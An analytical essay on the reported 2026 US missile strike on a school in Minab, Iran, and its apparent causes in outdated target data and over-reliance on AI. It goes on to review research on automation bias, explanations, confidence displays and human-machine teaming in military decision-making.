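On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while it was in session. Counts of the dead differ slightly, and none is final. Drop Site News reporters, who spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). Independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026), and Iranian state media reported 168.

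Lidovky.cz's *USA se dopustily válečných zločinů a Írán zločinů proti lidskosti, míní OSN* describes satellite images of the site. In 2013 the school shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had a new entrance. In December 2025 dozens of children were playing in the yard.

American responsibility for the strike is close to settled, although the administration has not directly accepted it. President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that a US military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible, and NPR later confirmed the finding. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on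 purpose. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" because the military had to take all feasible precautions whether or not it meant to hit a school.

#### What unnamed officials have said about the causes

The Pentagon has published no account of how the school became a target. The explanations come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some are better supported than others.

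Outdated target data is the best-supported explanation. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, investigators found that the United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes there and noted them in a digital tool, but it was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

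The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the fence had been up for about three years when the satellite took the picture. The imagery may not have shown that the building was a school, but it should have shown a building fenced off from the base, which was a reason to look again.

CNN reported a more serious claim in July, that the database itself had flagged intelligence on targets in Iran as out of date and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays the report, but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its wording deserves some caution. CNN also reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

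In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes of the strike: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The claim about AI is the vaguest. The article, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, doesn't specify which system people relied on or for what. Software may have put the school on a target list or moved it up one, or planners may have skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude nominated the school as a target, and a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake from the same database entry.

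The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. Officials told Bloomberg the inquiry had been all but complete for months, and people familiar with the plans said advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon officially said the investigation was still going on. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete.

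#### The UN mission's findings

A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 published its own findings on 17 September. Its members are independent experts, not UN staff, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base, according to an AP report in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The error therefore lay in the choice of target.

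The mission found no sign that anyone had used the school for military purposes. It considered the failure to update the target databases and confirm that the building was military to be more than negligence. *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes its conclusion that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This finding of recklessness did not require the experts to show that anyone knew the building was a school.

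"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot bring charges. The mission wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, so it probably had to infer what American planners knew. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission citing "credible civil society organizations" for the view that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation. The quoted passage adds no new evidence from inside the Pentagon. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings without offering a different account of the strike.

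#### Which premise failed

The reporting on Minab points to a lack of independent information at least as much as to speed, the explanation many commentators give. People had seven years after the analyst's note to correct the database entry, and several reviews did not lead anyone to do so. A commander who looked the building up on the day would have found it listed in the database as a naval facility.

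Commanders also had the authority to request target vetting, an optional check under US doctrine of the intelligence behind a target. It remains unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. As for competence, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

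### When reviewers consult the same database

Reviewers can catch more errors when they have independent information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. If reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, two remain. But if all 20 errors come from a faulty database, and reviewers check the targets against that same database, up to 20 remain.

In practice, some errors will come from the shared source and others won't. Let s be the share that comes from the shared database, and m the share of the other errors that a reviewer misses. The number of errors left after one review is

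20 × (s + (1 − s) × m).

The table sets m at a tenth. It assumes that reviewers never catch errors from the shared database, and that a second reviewer misses other errors independently of the first.

| Share of errors from the shared database | Left after one reviewer | Left after two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2 |
| Half | 11 | 10.1 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

Adding a second reviewer removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors in the top row and almost none in the other rows. Giving the first reviewer another source would be a better way to reduce errors. At Minab, a recent satellite image might have been enough to catch the error.

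Nominating more targets produces more errors and leaves reviewers less time to check each nomination. At 5,000 nominations a day, 100 would be wrong, and reviewers who still missed only a tenth of the errors would approve ten of them. If having six minutes per nomination instead of 29 made them miss half, they would approve 50, even without a faulty database.

Reviewers would also seldom see an error. At 1,000 targets a day, each of the 20 posts handles 50, or about 17 per eight-hour shift, so a reviewer would see one wrong target about every three shifts. Such long runs of correct output encourage automation bias.

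### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Governments and campaigners disagree about how to word the requirement for human involvement. The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many other states and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013.

In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the target and the setting, and that the aim is for a weapon to do what its commander intends. More manual control can work against that aim. For example, a missile that guides itself may be less likely to hit the wrong building than one that a tired operator steers.

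Article 36 argued that someone who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more exact in 2018 with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

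The phrases lead to different assessments of the Minab strike. A person presumably approved it, so a defender of the US wording could say that human judgment took place and then argue about whether it was appropriate. Under the tracking condition, the process failed regardless of who approved the strike, because the building had become a school and nothing in the process responded to that. If Lavender's reviewers did little more than check a target's sex, their review would fail the condition too.

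"Meaningful human control" therefore seems to describe better what people want from approval. It isn't much easier to enforce, though, because inspectors can't measure whether control is meaningful. The directive also covers only weapons, so software that only recommends targets mostly falls outside it. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has chosen arguably does too.

Rules that required a force to measure the four premises would be more useful than either phrase. The force could set a minimum review time, require one source that wasn't used to make the recommendation, test its reviewers, and count how often they reject targets. In the example with 20 wrong targets in 1,000, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors should reject about 18 wrong targets, plus some correct ones. If a unit approves thousands of targets and rejects none, either its system is almost perfect or its reviewers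 aren't checking.

### Whether AI-assisted targeting errs less than the older process

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that people working without it also make terrible mistakes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, said the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match, which a very simple program would have flagged at once. The Israeli army has also told the *Washington Post* that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

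The reply is plausible, and Minab doesn't refute it. A person put a note in the wrong tool, and the database depends on manual entry. Both are faults of the older process, and better software might have connected the note to the database. But no armed force has published error rates for AI and the older process on comparable targets, so the claim that AI already does better is unproven.

A process with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it produces more targets. Suppose the older process produces 100 targets a day and gets 4 percent wrong, while an AI-assisted one produces 1,000 and gets 2 percent wrong. The number of wrong targets rises from four to 20 a day. Hitting more targets may end some wars sooner and save lives overall, but a commander who argues this would need evidence about the war as well as the software's accuracy.

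Kunduz is a better argument for software that warns against strikes than for software that proposes them. A warning program can compare each target with no-strike lists, recent images and public maps. A false warning usually causes a delay, which can still matter when troops are under fire. If the program misses a problem, reviewers are no worse off than they were without it, as long as they don't treat the lack of a warning as clearance. When a program proposes a wrong target, it gives reviewers another error to find.

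If CNN's report is right, software issued a warning before the Minab strike, and commanders overrode it. Making such a warning hard to ignore may require blocking the strike until a named officer has looked at a recent image and recorded what it shows.

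## How explanations, confidence displays and training affect reliance

Blocking a strike until an officer has looked at a recent image forces a check. Most other remedies for poor reliance let operators skip it. Designers can have a system show its reasons or its confidence, withhold its advice until the operator has thought, or offer advice only when it is likely to help. Armed forces can also train operators better. A remedy works if it helps people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. Many remedies instead raise or lower people's willingness to accept any advice, right or wrong, which helps only a group that erred in the opposite direction.

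### Showing what an agent is doing and why

In 2014 the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues published a model of what an AI agent should show the person working with it. They borrowed from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and predict what will happen next. Chen's model has three matching levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and plan.
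- Level 2 is why it is doing it, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including its chance of success and how uncertain it is.

A resupply drone might show its route (level 1), the reason it avoided a ridge, which was a report of anti-aircraft guns (level 2), and a forecast that it will arrive in 14 minutes with a fifth of its battery left (level 3). An officer who knows the guns have moved can then correct the plan.

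*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three research programmes that tested the model on simulated military tasks. In one, people watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. When the display showed all three levels, they understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better than with two, and their workload did not rise. They also trusted the robot most with all three levels. The experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions.

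In another programme, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and others saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. When participants had no information about the new route, the reason alone improved their choices and made them less likely to accept advice uncritically. Adding the report's age cancelled the benefit, perhaps because it was hard to tell, for example, whether fog reported an hour ago was still there. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, reasons helped little and seemed to worsen the performance of people who rated themselves as prone to complacency.

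The third programme used a planning agent that recommended how to deploy uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues found that students were best at both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels of information, and that they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display. People again performed best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer to decide.

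In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with recommendations from a program that was right 75 percent of the time. When the display showed how the program had reached its recommendation and what it projected for each vehicle, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

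Transparency helps less when the advice is wrong. In two earlier studies by members of the same team, more transparency made people readier to agree with advice in general, and most of the gain came from accepting right advice. Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Showing an agent's reasons therefore seems to reduce under-reliance more dependably than over-reliance.

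### Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in fields from medicine to defence. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the answer is right, or let it direct their attention. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with coloured maps of the areas that had influenced an AI system. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage diagnoses of disease that wasn't there, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas. However, the differences between groups were not significant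 overall. Changing the amount of detail doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people selecting job candidates, and Jacobs and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists most.

What people say about a system can also differ from how they use it. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* combined explanations before a task with confidence ratings during it, and found only a weak correlation between trust and compliance. This may be because a heavy workload makes people comply more without trusting more. A contractor who shows that explanations increase users' trust in a system has therefore not shown that users use it better.

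Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this effect among 731 people who solved mazes with AI help, but only when the maze was hard and the explanation simple. A path through a maze takes a long time to find but can be checked quickly. An analyst can check a detector's explanation against the image if it lists "eight wheels and a raised rail", but not if it reports "vehicle shape: 62 percent of score".

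Romeo and Conti selected studies of over-reliance and left out conference papers, which is how computer scientists publish much of their work. Their review is therefore weaker evidence about under-reliance. Explanations did reduce under-reliance in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

### How a confidence score can mislead a careful user

A confidence score can help operators judge when to be careful only if it is calibrated. Suppose an analyst identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly on her own, and a tool gives each of its labels a score of either 90 or 70 percent. She sensibly accepts the labels scored 90 percent and identifies the other vehicles herself. The table compares her results over 100 images when the scores are accurate and when they are inflated, with only 75 percent of the labels scored 90 percent being correct.

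| Score shown | Images | Right answers if scores are accurate | Right answers if scores are inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (she accepts the label) | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| 70% (she judges for herself) | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 77 |

With inflated scores, the analyst does worse than she would without the tool, even though she has not been careless. Scores that are too low cause the opposite error. If 90 percent of the labels scored "70" were right, she would get four fewer correct answers by judging those 40 vehicles herself than by accepting the labels. A unit can guard against both errors by testing the tool on images whose contents it already knows and telling analysts how often labels scored "90" are right.

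Even an informative score may not help overall. About half the students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer. Their overall results were no better than those of students who saw no label. McGuirl and Sarter had earlier found that a regularly updated confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias about icing. But the pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice. If the answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60 percent chance of being right, someone who always rejects such answers will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

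### Uncertainty attached to each claim

An overall score for a language model's summary doesn't show which of its dozen claims is doubtful. Scores for individual claims should let an analyst check the weakest ones first. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who each answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could check them through links and a web search. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

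- The model gave one score for its whole answer.
- The model split its answer into linked reasoning steps and gave each a score.
- Shading on each word showed how improbable the model had found that word.

| | No uncertainty | One score | Score per step | Shading per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
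| Final answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The method may partly explain this, because the probability of a word measures the model's uncertainty about wording. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities when it has the fact right, and give a wrong name a high probability.

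People who saw scores for each step clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that this display steers people away from independent checks, but their figures for web searches are more reassuring. People who saw the scores searched on 34 percent of questions when the AI was wrong and only 16 percent when it was right, so they seem to have dropped mainly the searches they didn't need. They also accepted wrong answers no more often than the group shown no uncertainty, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

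The three displays differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the results can't show which level of detail is best by itself. The participants also didn't work in medicine, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. Analysts who know their subject and have more accurate confidence scores might benefit more from these displays.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

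Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's recommendation. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to request the AI's advice, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, and worked about as well when the advice was right. But participants preferred and trusted the simple explanations more, because the other designs took more mental effort. A headquarters that chose software by user satisfaction might well reject the design that better reduces over-reliance.

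Cabitza and colleagues had 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists make diagnoses either before or after seeing an AI's opinion. Seeing the AI's opinion first made the doctors more accurate, but also more likely to be swayed when it was wrong. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis, or came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. The better order therefore depends on how often the system is right and how much harm its errors do.

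Cao and colleagues found that people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it. When they had more time with the problem before seeing the suggestion, they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied the effect of delaying an AI's advice by about a second. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. In half the blocks, a coloured marker showed the AI's answer immediately, and the answer was right 78 percent of the time. In the other half, the answer came 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people classified 50 percent of objects correctly with instant advice and 61 percent with delayed advice.

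The delay may not have caused the improvement, because the delayed advice was also more accurate. Some people may have answered before the advice appeared, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the lighting changed between blocks. When the results are weighted by how often the AI was right, people with delayed advice still did worse than the AI alone, getting about 87 percent of objects right compared with 90 percent.

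Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, these teams reached 74 percent accuracy with instant advice and 100 percent with delayed advice. People who copy the same wrong cue make the same error. But these were not real teams, whose members can also talk each other into an error.

### Deciding when to offer advice

A system could instead withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 people who estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Their system used a learned rule to show the AI's estimate only when it seemed likely to improve the person's own.

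*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that this rule improved team performance. But by the paper's own scoring, people given selective advice averaged 57.5 points out of 100 per case, while people who answered first and then always saw the advice averaged 57.8.

Henrique and Santos propose a different method, which leaves all the advice visible and labels each opinion, human or AI, as one to trust or distrust in the case at hand. It uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option pays best, much as a gambler might learn which slot machine to play. A contextual bandit also takes account of the circumstances. For a vehicle that an analyst and a detector have both classified, it would work like this:

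1. The software collects the facts of the case, such as weather and altitude, along with the analyst's opinion, the detector's opinion and the provisional decision.
2. For each possible answer, it estimates from past cases the reward that the answer would bring, such as one point for being right.
3. In one version, it adds a bonus to answers it has rarely tried in similar cases, so that it keeps learning about them.
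4. It picks the answer with the highest total and labels the opinions that match it as trusted and the others as distrusted.
5. The team decides, the software receives the reward, and it updates its estimates.

In the version with the bonus, the total for each answer is

θ · x + √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is a list of numbers describing the case and the opinions, and θ holds the weights the software has learned for that answer, so θ · x is the expected reward. A summarises the past cases in which the software chose that answer. The square root is the bonus, which is larger when few of those cases resembled the present one.

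Henrique and Santos tried the method on records of earlier experiments. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos, gaining a point for each right diagnosis and losing one for each wrong one. A perfect record would have earned 8,619 points. The doctors with AI help scored 5,979 (about 85 percent correct), the AI alone 6,303 (about 87 percent) and the best version of the method 7,858 (about 96 percent). The method measures miscalibrated trust by how far a team falls short of a perfect score, here 8,619 − 5,979 = 2,640 points.

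These gains probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Nobody saw the labels while making a decision, and operators might ignore them or trust them too much. The best version also differed between datasets. On data about speed dating, one version scored 960 out of 2,400, well below the 1,537 that people with AI help scored. In three groups from that experiment, the AI was right exactly 70 percent of the time, which suggests that participants judged the same few dating profiles repeatedly. If so, the software may partly have memorised the answers. The method also needs prompt and accurate feedback, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge may be unavailable. For example, a targeting cell may never learn what was in a building it decided not to strike.

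*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a simpler design that shows a cue only when the system detects too much or too little trust, and mentions a study in which this improved team performance. Any design that sometimes shows no cue also needs to make clear what the absence of a cue means.

### General AI education and practice with failures

General AI education teaches people what AI can and can't do. The Pentagon's 2020 AI Education Strategy, for example, divided the workforce into six groups, from senior leaders to people who only use AI tools, and set out what each should learn.

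The evidence that such education improves reliance is indirect. The West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians, but their knowledge of AI didn't explain the difference. Romeo and Conti conclude that AI literacy enables appropriate reliance, but they base this partly on Horowitz and Kahn's survey, which didn't assign anyone to learn about AI.

Knowledge of the job itself may protect people better. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with AI help, and those trained in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice. Warnings can also help. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who had read that the system could make errors checked its advice more, and people who checked more made better decisions. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on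 checking, which casts some doubt on whether armed forces can count on accountability to keep officers alert.

Training that includes failures lets operators experience how a particular system goes wrong. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of such training on 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Participants who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the researchers cautioned that such training may not completely remove the risk of over-reliance.

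Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. Instructors also have difficulty teaching trainees about rare errors. A tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time makes about two errors in a session of 100 images, too few to learn from. An instructor who adds 30 more errors should tell trainees the real rate afterwards, or they may leave expecting the tool to fail a third of the time.

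Patriot crews in 2003 had little practice with false alarms. The US Army has since run advanced courses for Patriot crews, including one called Top Gun. Instructors could measure the effect of such a course by inserting false missile tracks into simulations before and after it, then counting both the friendly aircraft that crews engage and the real missiles they let through. Both counts are needed because a crew that never fired would engage no friendly aircraft. The virtual environment that Mezzacappa and colleagues built to measure soldiers' trust would also suit such practice, because it reproduces errors from earlier exercises.

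### Which errors each remedy reduces

| Remedy | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shows its plan, reasons and forecast | Mixed results | Usually less | Sometimes none, sometimes slower decisions |
| Explanation of a single answer | Less if it makes checking easy, sometimes more | Sometimes less | Time to read it |
| Confidence score | Less when the score is low | More when the score is low | Slower on low-confidence cases |
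| Answering before seeing advice | Less | Sometimes more | A full judgement in every case |
| Practice with failures | Probably less | Possibly more | Training time and more checking later |

Having analysts answer before they see the software's advice is among the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance, but it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. At ten seconds per vehicle, an analyst would need almost 28 hours to judge all 10,000 vehicles on the highway before seeing the detector's flags. Judging only the 590 flagged vehicles would be much quicker, but an analyst who knows that every vehicle in the pile was flagged already knows the detector's answer. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged vehicles would hide that answer, and the job would take about three hours and 20 minutes. These estimates leave out selective advice because its effect on live military work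 is too uncertain.

That seems worth the time before a strike, when accepting a wrong label can kill someone. When staff ignore a good tool in routine work, showing them its reasons takes less time and is more likely to help.

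## What makes a human-machine team reliable

Most remedies for over-reliance and under-reliance concern one person who reads a system's output and then decides. Much military work ties people and machines together more closely. People and AI systems form a human-machine team when they share a goal and their tasks depend on one another. A gun crew that reads a weather forecast isn't in a team with the forecasting program, because the program would produce the same forecast without them. A pilot and an uncrewed jet that carries extra missiles for her are a team, because she can't fire those missiles without the jet and the jet can't attack anything until she picks a target. Either can fail because of the other, so testing the pilot and the jet separately doesn't show how reliable they are together.

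### What joint work requires

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues set out four requirements for joint work between people and machines: a shared goal, common ground, mutual predictability and the ability to redirect one another. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) builds similar ideas into a model of military teams.

Software shares a commander's goal when whatever it maximises matches what the commander wants. A planning tool that counts only destroyed targets doesn't share the goal of a commander who also wants to keep his tanker aircraft safe. Common ground means that both sides work from the same facts about the situation. If a convoy commander hears on the radio that a bridge is down, but the robotic trucks behind him still have it on their map, he and the trucks will plan different routes. Understanding the machine better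 may not be enough. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which structured exercises helped people understand the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's results.

Mutual predictability is the hardest condition to maintain. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on pairing soldiers with AI, reports that soldiers in the best small units can recognise a comrade's silhouette and walk in the dark, and that the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style. This takes months of living and working together, but a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight. Even a better version may cause trouble, because operators have learned where the old one failed. Bansal and colleagues once found that improving an AI model made the team perform worse.

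In a human-machine team, either member can redirect the other. Pilots can order an uncrewed aircraft onto a safe heading, as the test pilot mentioned earlier did when an agent made a bad turn. Since 2014, many US F-16s have carried Auto GCAS, a system that takes control and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The pilot can override it, and it waits until the last moment so that it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying.

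### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether to call the machine a teammate. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Trusted Partners*, says the US military wants intelligent machines to be trusted partners to their operators as well as tools.

One practical reason to speak of a team is that designers then have to ask not only whether the machine works, but also whether it reports trouble in time and whether people can redirect it. "Tool" also understates the role of software that acts without waiting for a request. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes agents that take the initiative on jobs staff officers used to do. The Air Force wants them to draft plans and reports, but leaves it to people to order the use of lethal force.

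Critics think calling a machine a teammate implies too much. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams would eventually reject them as untrustworthy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools", partly because it keeps responsibility with the people who use them. A machine also can't be punished and sacrifices nothing for the unit.

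Soldiers' affection for their machines could also make a team less reliable. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, some of whom named their robots and felt sad when they lost one. They said this didn't affect their decisions. If it did, a soldier might hesitate to send a robot towards a bomb, even though that is the robot's purpose.

"Team" seems a fair description of work in which tasks depend on one another, and the word directs attention to problems that a tool's designer might miss. But the critics seem to be right that this doesn't make the machine a member that is owed loyalty or can share the blame.

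### When a team beats both of its members

A team shows complementarity if it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. This is a high standard, because a weak analyst helped by a strong detector will usually improve, but the pair may still do worse than the detector alone.

Suppose a machine labels 90 percent of vehicles correctly as military or civilian, a person labels 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Of 100 vehicles:

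| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Machine wrong** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 74 vehicles and disagree on 26. If the team accepts every label they agree on, it gets 72 of those 74 right. To beat the machine's 90, it must also settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (about 69 percent) correctly.

Suppose a person and a machine are both right on 72 cases and disagree on another 26, where the machine is right on 18 and the person on 8. Tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would give the team about 85 correct answers in total. Always siding with the machine would give 90, which makes the person redundant, and perfect judgement would give 98. The person therefore adds accuracy only if the team can choose between the two answers better than by always siding with the more accurate member.

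Accurate confidence scores can allow a human-machine team to do better than either the person or the tool alone. When the scores were accurate, an analyst who accepted the tool's high-scoring labels and judged the other images herself got 86% right, compared with 80% on her own and 82% for the tool alone.

A more accurate machine demands better judgement from the person. If the machine were right 98 percent of the time, the team would have to settle over 92 percent of disagreements correctly to beat it. Shared errors also make the machine harder to beat. If the person and the machine both mislabel six vehicles in 100 instead of two, perhaps because the same nets fool them, they disagree on only 18. The team must then settle more than 14 of those correctly, and even settling all 18 correctly would bring its accuracy only to 94 percent.

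### What experiments have found

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was small and appeared mainly in decision tasks. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

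Teams tended to do better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. In one bird-identification task, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55 percent for people, 73 percent for the AI and 69 percent for the two together. People who are good at a task may also be better at noticing the machine's mistakes.

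These experiments mostly predate capable language models, but some later ones had similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors made treatment decisions. GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of the model alone. Perhaps the doctors had learned to benefit from the model, or the task suited it better, but again there was no sign that doctors and the model together did better than the model alone.

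An armed force can't assume that a person makes a human-machine team more accurate than the machine alone. Even when the team is less accurate, the force may have good reasons to keep the person, who may prevent the worst errors or take over when conditions change.

### Combining two answers

If people settle disagreements badly, software could settle them instead. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what is lost when software does this, in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They assume that each team member sorts cases into groups, many fine ones for an expert and a few coarse ones for a novice, and is calibrated within each group.

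Software can use both members by merging their answers, which is called combination. A common method multiplies odds, as with the two detectors on the highway. If the machine puts the odds that a vehicle is military at 9 to 1, and a person who is right 80 percent of the time calls it civilian, the software divides the odds by four. The result is 9 to 4, or a 69 percent chance that the vehicle is military.

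Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined probability can stay calibrated for the machine's groups but generally not for the person's, because the software receives only the person's answer. The software treats an answer of "civilian" the same whether she is nearly certain or barely leaning that way.

The method also produces overconfident predictions when both members look at the same picture, as it would with two detectors fooled by the same decoy. In a test with 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, the best-calibrated version of a model never produced the best combined predictions.

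The problem does not arise when the human and the model have different information. In a second test, on skin lesions, the model saw photographs while a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated model did give the best combined result in this test. Because the humans were simulated, the test is better evidence for the mathematics than for how real doctors would perform.

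### Why delegation fails when the person knows more

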